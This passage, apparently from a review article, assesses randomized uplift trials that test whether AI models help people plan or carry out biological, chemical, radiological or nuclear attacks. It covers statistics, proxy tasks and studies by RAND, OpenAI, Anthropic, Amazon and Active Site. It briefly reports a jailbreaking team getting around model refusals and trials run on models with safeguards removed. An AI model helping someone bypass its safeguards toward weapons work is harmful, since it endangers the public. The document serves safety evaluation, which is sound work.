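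The second case becomes more likely as AI agents get better at carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The user may only have to state a goal and wait. METR's developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to report how long a task had taken. Once a model can finish the whole task, the participants' prompting skill matters much less, and comparing AI alone with people alone may describe the threat better than the usual trial. The AI-alone condition is also easy to repeat when a new model appears, but it is less useful for laboratory work, where a model without robotic equipment can write instructions but cannot carry them out.

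### Proxy tasks

Trials use a proxy task, a safe task that needs similar skills to the harmful one, because asking volunteers to make a biological weapon or attack a real hospital would be irresponsible. The harmful task that the proxy represents is called the target. At Los Alamos, putting a gene into bacteria was the proxy for more dangerous laboratory work.

The gap between proxy and target can distort the result in either direction. Safe laboratory procedures tend to have good free instructions online, so the internet-only group may do better on the proxy than it would on the target, which would make uplift look too small. A model may also know less about the target than about a common textbook procedure, which would make uplift look too large. The Los Alamos participants also received all their materials and equipment, so their success rates don't reflect the difficulty of getting them,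 which may be the main obstacle for a real attacker.

A trial also usually covers only one pathway to harm. One of the practitioners warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on others.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test whether proxy tasks are valid. Researchers would score tasks on 18 features, such as complexity, the chemistry involved and the tools required, and use the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. They would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, a protein-making proxy and its target have a similarity of 0.78, which translates to an 88% chance that the proxy is valid.

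With the parameters in the illustration, a proxy with no similarity to its target would have a 68% chance of being valid. "Valid" means that uplift on the two tasks has a correlation of at least 0.25, and at 0.25, uplift on one task explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other. Checking a proxy directly would require measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which the proxy is meant to avoid. Researchers can test the method on pairs of safe tasks, but they have to assume that it also works for dangerous ones.

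### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Ceiling and floor effects can both hide real uplift from AI. In a ceiling effect, nearly everyone in the internet-only group succeeds, so AI has little room to improve the result. In a floor effect, nobody in either group succeeds, so the trial cannot distinguish a useless model from one that helped people complete most of the task.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to reveal much, but staff had helped participants who got stuck, which raised both groups' success rates. The daily results are more informative than the total because they show that the second day's work was the main obstacle for both groups. On the first day, four of five people without AI and all five with it completed their work. On the second day, one of the remaining four without AI succeeded, compared with three of five with it. Everyone who reached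 the third day finished.

The paper recommends dividing a task into segments and letting people attempt each segment even if they failed the one before. Researchers can then see uplift on the early steps even if nobody completes the whole task. Running a small pilot first also helps show whether the task is too easy or too hard.

The paper's other suggestion is to make an easy task harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabeling samples. This needs more caution, because the obstacle should be one that the attacker would really face. If the model is good at spotting mislabeled samples, for example, the trial will find an uplift that matters only to attackers whose samples are mislabeled.

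### How many people a trial needs

A well-designed trial can still miss a real effect if the trial is too small. *Power* is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 95% power, a trial misses such an effect one time in 20. The *significance level* is the chance that a trial finds an effect when there is none. At 5%, a model that makes no difference will still appear to make one in about one trial in 20.

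Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, and researchers want 95% power to detect a rise to 10% at the 5% significance level. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and the 13 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The expression in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 715. A slightly more careful formula gives 720. To detect a rise from 5% to 25%, the trial needs only about 80 people per group. The difference is four times as large, and its square, by which the formula divides, is 16 times as large.

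Few trials are big enough to detect the smaller effect. The median trial in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. With two equal groups and a 5% baseline success rate, a trial of that size would have 95% power only if AI raised success to about 30%. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four do not give their sample size and two had only eight or ten people per condition. In a pass-or-fail trial with eight people per group, even four successes with AI and none without would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by scoring partial progress or time taken.

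### Missed dangers and false alarms

A statistically insignificant result does not show that a model is safe. If two of 40 people succeed in each group of a trial, the observed difference is zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from roughly minus 8 to plus 8 percentage points. The model could have more than doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. Before the trial, researchers set a limit at the smallest uplift that would matter. They can report that any effect is acceptably small only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. With a limit of five percentage points and a true success rate of 5% in both groups, a trial would need almost 500 people per group to have a 95% chance of passing. Showing that a model adds little uplift can therefore take far more people than showing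 that it adds a lot.

Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they recommend equivalence tests, 95% power and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. Corrections are needed because a trial with many outcomes can produce significant results by chance. The common Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten outcomes each needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This prevents many false alarms but can hide a real danger, so Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results.

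*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for any new causal claim about AI, even when a trial has only one outcome. It recommends this because researchers in a young field have many ways to analyze their data, and early false findings can set bad precedents. The threshold protects against restrictions or alarming headlines based on chance results, and equally against inflated claims about AI's benefits.

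The stricter threshold requires about half as many people again. These are approximate numbers per group for 95% power:

| Rise in success rate | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 720 | 1,100 |
| 5% to 15% | 230 | 350 |
| 5% to 25% | 80 | 120 |

If a study has only 80 people per group, the chance of missing a fivefold increase rises from 5% to about 22% under the lower significance threshold. Very small trials can't meet that threshold at all. Even if all five people with AI at Los Alamos had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the standard test for small samples would have given a p-value of 0.008, which is still above the threshold.

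Romero-Severson and colleagues would drop formal significance testing from uplift studies because people differ too much and the trials are usually too small. They recommend taking detailed measurements and observing how people use the AI instead. These methods can reveal how a model helps, but they can't show whether a difference such as three successes in one group and one in the other was more than luck.

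The first two positions differ less than their thresholds suggest. Under both, researchers would register their plans in advance and report effect sizes with confidence intervals, and the guidelines also allow equivalence tests. Under the guidelines, a result with a p-value of 0.03 would be called "suggestive" rather than dismissed. A suggestive result is too weak to establish that a model increases risk, but it can be a good reason to delay an open-weight release until someone has repeated the trial. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for a direct repetition, so the second trial could be smaller than a first trial held to 0.005.

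## Trials of planning and computer-based tasks

Most trials of weapons-related uplift take place at a computer. Volunteers, some with AI and some without, write a plan or answer technical questions, and researchers have experts score the results or use an answer key. Nobody carries out the plans, so researchers can study subjects that would be too dangerous to test in a laboratory.

### RAND's teams of 2023

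*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial that used language models from the summer of 2023. RAND asked 12 teams of three researchers to play malicious groups planning a biological attack, with three teams working on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet plus one of two unnamed models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

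Four experts in biology and four in security scored how feasible each plan was, from 1 for unworkable to 9 for flawless. They then met to discuss their disagreements and submitted final scores. RAND combined the biological score b and the operational score s into a viability score, √(b × s), because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan with one weak part scores lower under this formula than it would with an ordinary average. For example, a plan that scored 1.25 on biology and 4.50 on operations got 2.37 instead of 2.88.

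Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with AI averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, so if AI made no difference, about 64% of such trials would show a gap at least this large. The trial therefore found no evidence of uplift, but with four teams in one group and eight in the other, it was unlikely to detect a modest one. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of AI, so the data are consistent with AI raising the average score by more than a fifth or lowering it by a third.

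With so few teams, one team could shift the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its assignment, and Mouton and colleagues suspect that it underperformed. Leaving out that scenario changes the difference from −0.22 to about −0.6.

RAND also ran three extra teams with AI, which brought the total to 15. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans were among the three lowest-scoring. The third was skilled at jailbreaking (getting around a model's refusals), and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. But only four experts graded that plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team seemed to owe its score to careful reading of published research rather than to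 the model. A team's members seemed to affect its score more than access to AI did.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. We can learn little from their results about the same model without its safeguards.

The low scores are more informative than the comparison. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that RAND counted as satisfactory, so the 2023 models had not made these teams competent planners. RAND went further in its public summary, stating that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote that this may be an overstatement because the trial tested only planning.

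### OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, also from January 2024, reports a trial with more participants and much less time for each. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They worked individually on five research tasks in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version, so any larger gain among the experts could be due to their expertise or to the missing safeguards.

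On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. People with GPT-4 did not finish faster. OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

That verdict depended on the Bonferroni correction. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, and correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, the company said the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

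Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had understated the danger. He said OpenAI had one obvious question to test, whether people are more accurate with AI, and so did not need to correct for multiple comparisons. He also objected that a trial with 25 people in each group could not prove that AI had no effect.

The argument about the correction holds if OpenAI picked total accuracy as the main outcome before seeing the data. Outsiders can't verify that, because OpenAI listed accuracy beside four other measures without naming a main one. Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. More experts reached a high score with AI than without it on all five tasks. If the tasks were like independent coin tosses, AI would lead on all five only one time in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include a few better researchers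 would tend to lead on every task. On one task, four of the 25 experts with AI reached the high score, compared with one of the 25 without. If AI made no difference, at least four of those five successes would still fall in the AI group about 17% of the time.

GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, but no significance test can show whether the help was enough to matter. OpenAI did not know how large a gain in these scores would make an attack more likely. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, it considered a missed danger potentially far worse than a false alarm.

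The scoring may also have hidden some of the effect. Walsh points out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who found nearly everything could score about the same as someone who found nothing. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) still described the existing studies of biological risk from AI as nascent.

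### How Anthropic turned a ratio into a decision

Anthropic's first result was also negative. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list a 2024 trial of Claude 3 in which 30 experts worked in three groups and showed no significant uplift. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Elsewhere in the paper, they write that Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3 had no control group, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

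Trials of later models had a different result. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had only 8 to 10 people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven AI developers and listed no such trial for the other six.

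People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to figures collected by Gupta and colleagues. These are ratios of rubric scores, not success rates, so a plan could earn 2.5 times as many points and still be certain to fail because of one missing step. Anthropic therefore also counted critical failures, and plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer. The groups were small, so the true ratios could be well above or below the measured ones.

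In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter rules, which it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The rules aim to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic designed the rules for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy weapons that could cause such harm.

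Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 had reached that level. Under such a rule, a trial doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before the developer acts, so a small, noisy trial leads to more caution. RAND and OpenAI, by contrast, had treated their own inconclusive results as mildly reassuring.

Sonnet 4 did not get the same protections, so in practice Anthropic treated a ratio of 1.70 as low enough to go without them, but not a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic based its decisions on other tests of the models' knowledge of biology as well as these ratios.

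Anthropic set no ratio for the next level up, which concerns help to people who are already experts. According to the document Anthropic published with the Claude 4 models, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning the model and then wrote a report. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place but thought the model unlikely to help experts to a seriously worrying degree. Such judgments matter more now that the question has moved from novices to experts. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic assessed whether the model could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic concluded it could not.

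### Novices, experts and models on the same questions

Plans have no answer key, so their scores depend on the graders' opinions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) instead reports results for 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that have known answers and are relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 90 minutes for many of the questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. When allowed AI, they could consult several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare the answers.

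The main result, that novices were "4.16 times more accurate" with AI, is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of about 12% to 27%, starting from 5%.

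This is a large effect even at the lower end, though much of it comes from very few people. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and film answered the written questions, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each. The roughly 200 written questions are enough to measure the uplift for those ten people fairly well, but other novices might gain more or less.

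AI made no clear difference on the longest task, where novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task. They had also given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage because nobody had to find the paper. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and a novice with a good reading list would gain less from AI.

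Scores from human experts were available for four of the eight task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, while experts scored 0.222. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so the result does not show that novices with AI would beat experts given the same time.

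Models alone often scored higher than novices with AI. Models alone scored 0.492 on a molecular biology test and 0.605 on LAB-Bench, another question set, while novices with AI scored 0.253 and 0.422. The synergy ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed is therefore about 0.5 for the first test and 0.7 for the second. Novices with AI did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone. A few participants had found some of those questions posted online in full, which may have helped them.

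Participants who relied more on the models tended to do better, so this trial probably understates what a more practiced user could achieve with the same models. But novices were poor at judging which answers to trust. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 0.45. An attacker who trusted wrong answers in the same way would have to discover the mistakes through failed attempts.

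Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. They based this figure mainly on what participants wrote in their responses and notes. It would include anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it, so it may overstate the share who had no difficulty.

### Amazon's study of creating and improving plans

Amazon published a much larger planning trial in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model with 527 participants and 67 expert graders, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats separately. Participants in the first three domains had completed at least one relevant college-level course but did not have a degree in the subject. Those in the nuclear domain needed no coursework and could have taken at most two courses.

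The researchers excluded people with more skill partly because they thought existing expertise would inflate the measured uplift. In a randomized trial, however, skilled participants are more likely to make uplift look small.

Amazon divided the participants in each domain into three groups:

- The crossover group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second.
- The control-only group wrote plans without AI on the first day and then stopped.
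- The treatment-only group wrote plans with AI on the first day and then stopped.

With these groups, the researchers could separate two kinds of help. *Generative uplift* is the help a model gives in creating a plan from scratch, measured by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with all the plans written without AI. *Revisionist uplift* is the help it gives in improving an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans.

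The measured revisionist uplift is probably too high, because nobody revised a plan without AI. The crossover group's improvement therefore includes whatever people would have gained from a night's sleep and up to four more hours of work. A fourth group that used only the internet on both days would have shown how large that gain was.

At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI. They scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated the chances of success. When two graders disagreed widely, another joined them.

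Amazon defined *material uplift* before collecting the data. The gain on at least one measure had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and had to be at least 10% of the scale, meaning one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability. Both conditions had to hold for creating plans and for improving them. On RAND's 1-to-9 scale, 10% would be 0.8 points, about the largest gain that RAND's trial could not exclude.

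Because the rule sets a minimum gain, a trivial difference found in a very large trial does not count as a danger. However, the 10% figure is a convention, and nobody has shown that a gain of one point makes an attack more likely to succeed. The rule is also strict. A model whose true gain was exactly 10% of the scale would fall short about half the time by chance, and a model must reach the minimum on both kinds of uplift. A model that greatly helped people create plans but did little to improve plans they already had would show no material uplift under this rule, even though many attackers would start without a plan.

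One of the study's supporting criteria was the share of model-assisted work that graders rated as expert-level, with a threshold of 10%. Another was reliability, which the researchers assessed by comparing the graders' estimates of success with the record of real plots. The table shows the lower of the two panels' average estimates of the probability that a plan would lead to delivery of the weapon (or, in the nuclear case, the material), next to the level Amazon required.

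| Domain | Participants | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Required level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The participants in the table add up to 531, four more than the 527 in the text. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is too small to change any result. The number of graders also looks inconsistent, because some experts are listed twice. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, or 78 in all, but the 11 radiological experts and the 11 nuclear experts were largely the same people. Counting them once gives 67.

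The radiological verdict is harder to reconcile with the paper's text. Material uplift requires gains in both creating and improving plans, yet the paper's account of the radiological results mentions only significant generative uplift. Its recommendations include investigating why the model provided generative uplift in that domain, but they don't mention revision either. The technical graders estimated a 28% chance of delivery for radiological plans created with AI, but only 17% for those revised with AI. These figures can't measure revisionist uplift, which depends on the first-day scores, but they give no sign that AI was as useful for revision. The evidence that the model helped people create radiological plans is fairly clear, but it is less clear whether the model met Amazon's full rule.

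The reliability criterion also makes a radiological finding more likely, because Amazon based the required levels on how often past plots led to use of a weapon. Only three of 42 known radiological plots did, so the radiological level was 7%. About 55% of the 387 known chemical plots did, so the chemical level was 55%. The radiological plans, at 23%, would have failed the chemical or biological standard, and the chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed the radiological one. Because the criterion doesn't compare the plans with those written without AI, it measures the quality of a plan, not how much the model contributed to it.

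Expert-level ratings barely distinguished the domains, since all four easily passed the 10% threshold. A model can apparently give instruction that experts rate highly without making the resulting plan much better than one based on web searches. In at least one domain, the results for creating plans and for improving them showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so a trial that measured only one of these tasks would have given a misleading picture of the model.

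Amazon's study found the least uplift in biology, although Anthropic had found much higher scores for biological planning and Zhang and colleagues had found large gains on biology questions. The studies used different models, tasks and participants, so their results may not conflict. Answering a difficult laboratory question correctly is also only a small part of planning an attack. Still, people who each read only one of these studies could form very different views of the biological risk from AI.

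After the trial, Amazon added training examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated the filters around the model. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon retested it, but they give neither scores nor a sample size. These omissions matter because, under Amazon's rule, a model also passes if the trial is too small to detect a gain. An equivalence test against the 10% limit would be stronger evidence.

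### Grading plans that nobody carries out

The graders in these trials predicted whether a plan would work, and no one can check their predictions. Amazon's two panels judged the same biological plans written with AI. The technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, and the operational experts put it at 19.6%. The gap is too wide for either figure to be a reliable estimate of the real danger.

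Differences between groups are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because a grader who is too optimistic about every plan raises both groups' scores, and the error largely cancels out. An error that affects one group more than the other still distorts the comparison. AI tends to produce long, detailed text, and graders may reward the detail even when it adds nothing useful. OpenAI raised this possibility about its own completeness scores, because people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. Amazon's staff removed remarks that revealed the use of AI, but experienced graders may still have recognized the style.

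Other parts of an attack may also be harder than planning. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, even without AI, yet biological attacks have been rare. It concluded that laboratory access and practical expertise were more likely to be the main obstacles.

The trials could also miss real dangers. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a first plan, while an actual attacker might have months and could return to the model each time something went wrong. Grading the plans can't measure the help a model gives after a plan fails, which may be when it is most useful.

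## Trials in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on written questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti cites this result and explains that it made safety testing harder. As long as models did worse than experts on such questions, developers could use the scores to help rule out danger. Once models did better, developers could no longer use the scores that way, but the scores didn't show that a beginner with a chatbot could carry out an experiment either.

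That depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and mostly learned by doing the work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that it has been one of the main obstacles to biological weapons. Staff at a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it. They still needed five years to produce it, with scientists from Russia working alongside them. She adds that a novice can't recognize an AI model's mistakes, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone laboratory skills.

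Other researchers think safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as an obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity research group SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate skills that are easy to learn from those that are not. They estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills, which even high-school students pick up.

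These examples don't show how much a novice could do with AI. The Norwegian succeeded, but an unknown number of others failed. Most students have a teacher. The Soviet staff had to produce a finished weapon, which is much harder than a basic laboratory procedure. None of them had a chatbot to consult when something went wrong.

### Eight weeks without an instructor

The largest laboratory trial of AI uplift for novices took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report on its 153 participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half studied biological subjects, so many were new to the laboratory but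 not to biology.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were "core" tasks: growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own protocols and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

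The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous exchanges. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet-only group's devices and network, but four people in that group admitted to occasional AI use. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

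Participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them before assessment. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance. They lowered the standard for success in virus production after the trial but before they knew who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

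Neither group could send emails or post questions on forums. A real novice without AI could ask strangers for advice, so this restriction may have inflated the measured uplift. The researchers also prohibited study outside the sessions, although a real attacker would be free to do so.

### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table combines these results with the rates for each task, which come from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

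| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

On the main outcome, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval for this risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

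The trial had so little power because the work was harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which 75 people per group would have been enough. At the success rate they saw in the internet-only group, the trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17% and a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect in the original plan, because a 40.4% success rate would have meant about 31 people with AI finishing, and four did.

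Cell culture gives the best evidence that AI helped. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The difference in success rates has a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in AI's favor as evidence. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. Excluding people after random assignment can make the two groups less alike, although similar numbers dropped out of each.

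Hong and colleagues then combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model, so that the estimate for each task drew partly on the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers added this analysis after completion rates turned out low, so it deserves less weight than one planned from the start.

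People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the last four tasks. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people were involved throughout and nobody could reach a later step without passing the earlier ones. A group that starts better will therefore tend to lead at nearly every step. The more careful analysis put the probability of a benefit at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

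The trial proves neither that the models were safe nor that they increased novices' abilities. I think a modest benefit fits the numbers best, though no benefit remains plausible, and my reading is too subjective to base policy on.

Completing the workflow would not have produced a weapon. Active Site supplied the materials and equipment, participants did the tasks separately, and the virus they produced is simpler to build than influenza.

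The participants may also have got less from the models than a more practiced user would. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyze. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

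### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
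|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25. The trial's results don't rule out a ratio that high, since the interval extends to 2.62. They are much harder to reconcile with the forecast that 27% of the AI group would succeed, which would have meant about 21 successes.

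The virologists made the largest errors, but mostly in forecasting how novices would do without AI. They expected AI to raise success by a third, which is close to the pooled ratio of 1.32. There were only 17 virologists, so their median could easily have been different, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers asked them to imagine a later trial with success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, the median rose to 0.7%. The imagined success rate was five times higher with AI, but the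 estimated risk little more than doubled, presumably because a novice who can do the core tasks still faces many other obstacles. These are opinions about an event with almost no track record, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the percentages.

### Choosing a task that can reveal uplift

Active Site's trouble with success rates was the reverse of what happened in the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, where Romero-Severson and colleagues thought the task had been too easy. They recommend five properties for a laboratory task, in order of importance:

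- **Safe.** No likely mistake should create a hazard.
- **Resolving.** Very few people, or none, should be able to finish without AI.
- **Representative.** The task should resemble something that a plausible attacker would need to do.
- **Segmented.** People who fail one part should still be able to attempt the next.
- **Objective.** Scores should come from measurements, with as little judgment by observers as possible.

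Active Site chose well by the second standard, since only 6.6% of people finished without AI. But with so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a large increase in the success rate. Cell culture, by contrast, was easier than expected. Experts had thought it would be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can learn some laboratory skills quickly, though the low success rates on other tasks show that this is not true of every skill.

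The Active Site tasks were only partly separate. Participants who failed at cloning could still try to produce a virus, because the researchers supplied the DNA, but they first had to succeed at cell culture. More people with AI did so. Among those who succeeded at cell culture, about 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet-only group produced the virus. In the full groups, the figures were 18% and 12%, a larger relative gap.

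The Los Alamos pilot also showed how much a model's usefulness can depend on the equipment. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could handle speech and video often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1 and its "deep research" mode, although users then complained that the long answers slowed them down. A model may describe a procedure well and still be of little use with an unfamiliar machine, so a trial with standard, well-documented equipment could overstate how much a model would help an attacker who has to improvise.

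### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The cloning results at first looked like strong evidence that practical skill was the barrier. Participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to combine and how, then do the work by hand. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, or 21% of the 56, which suggested that most people failed during the lab work.

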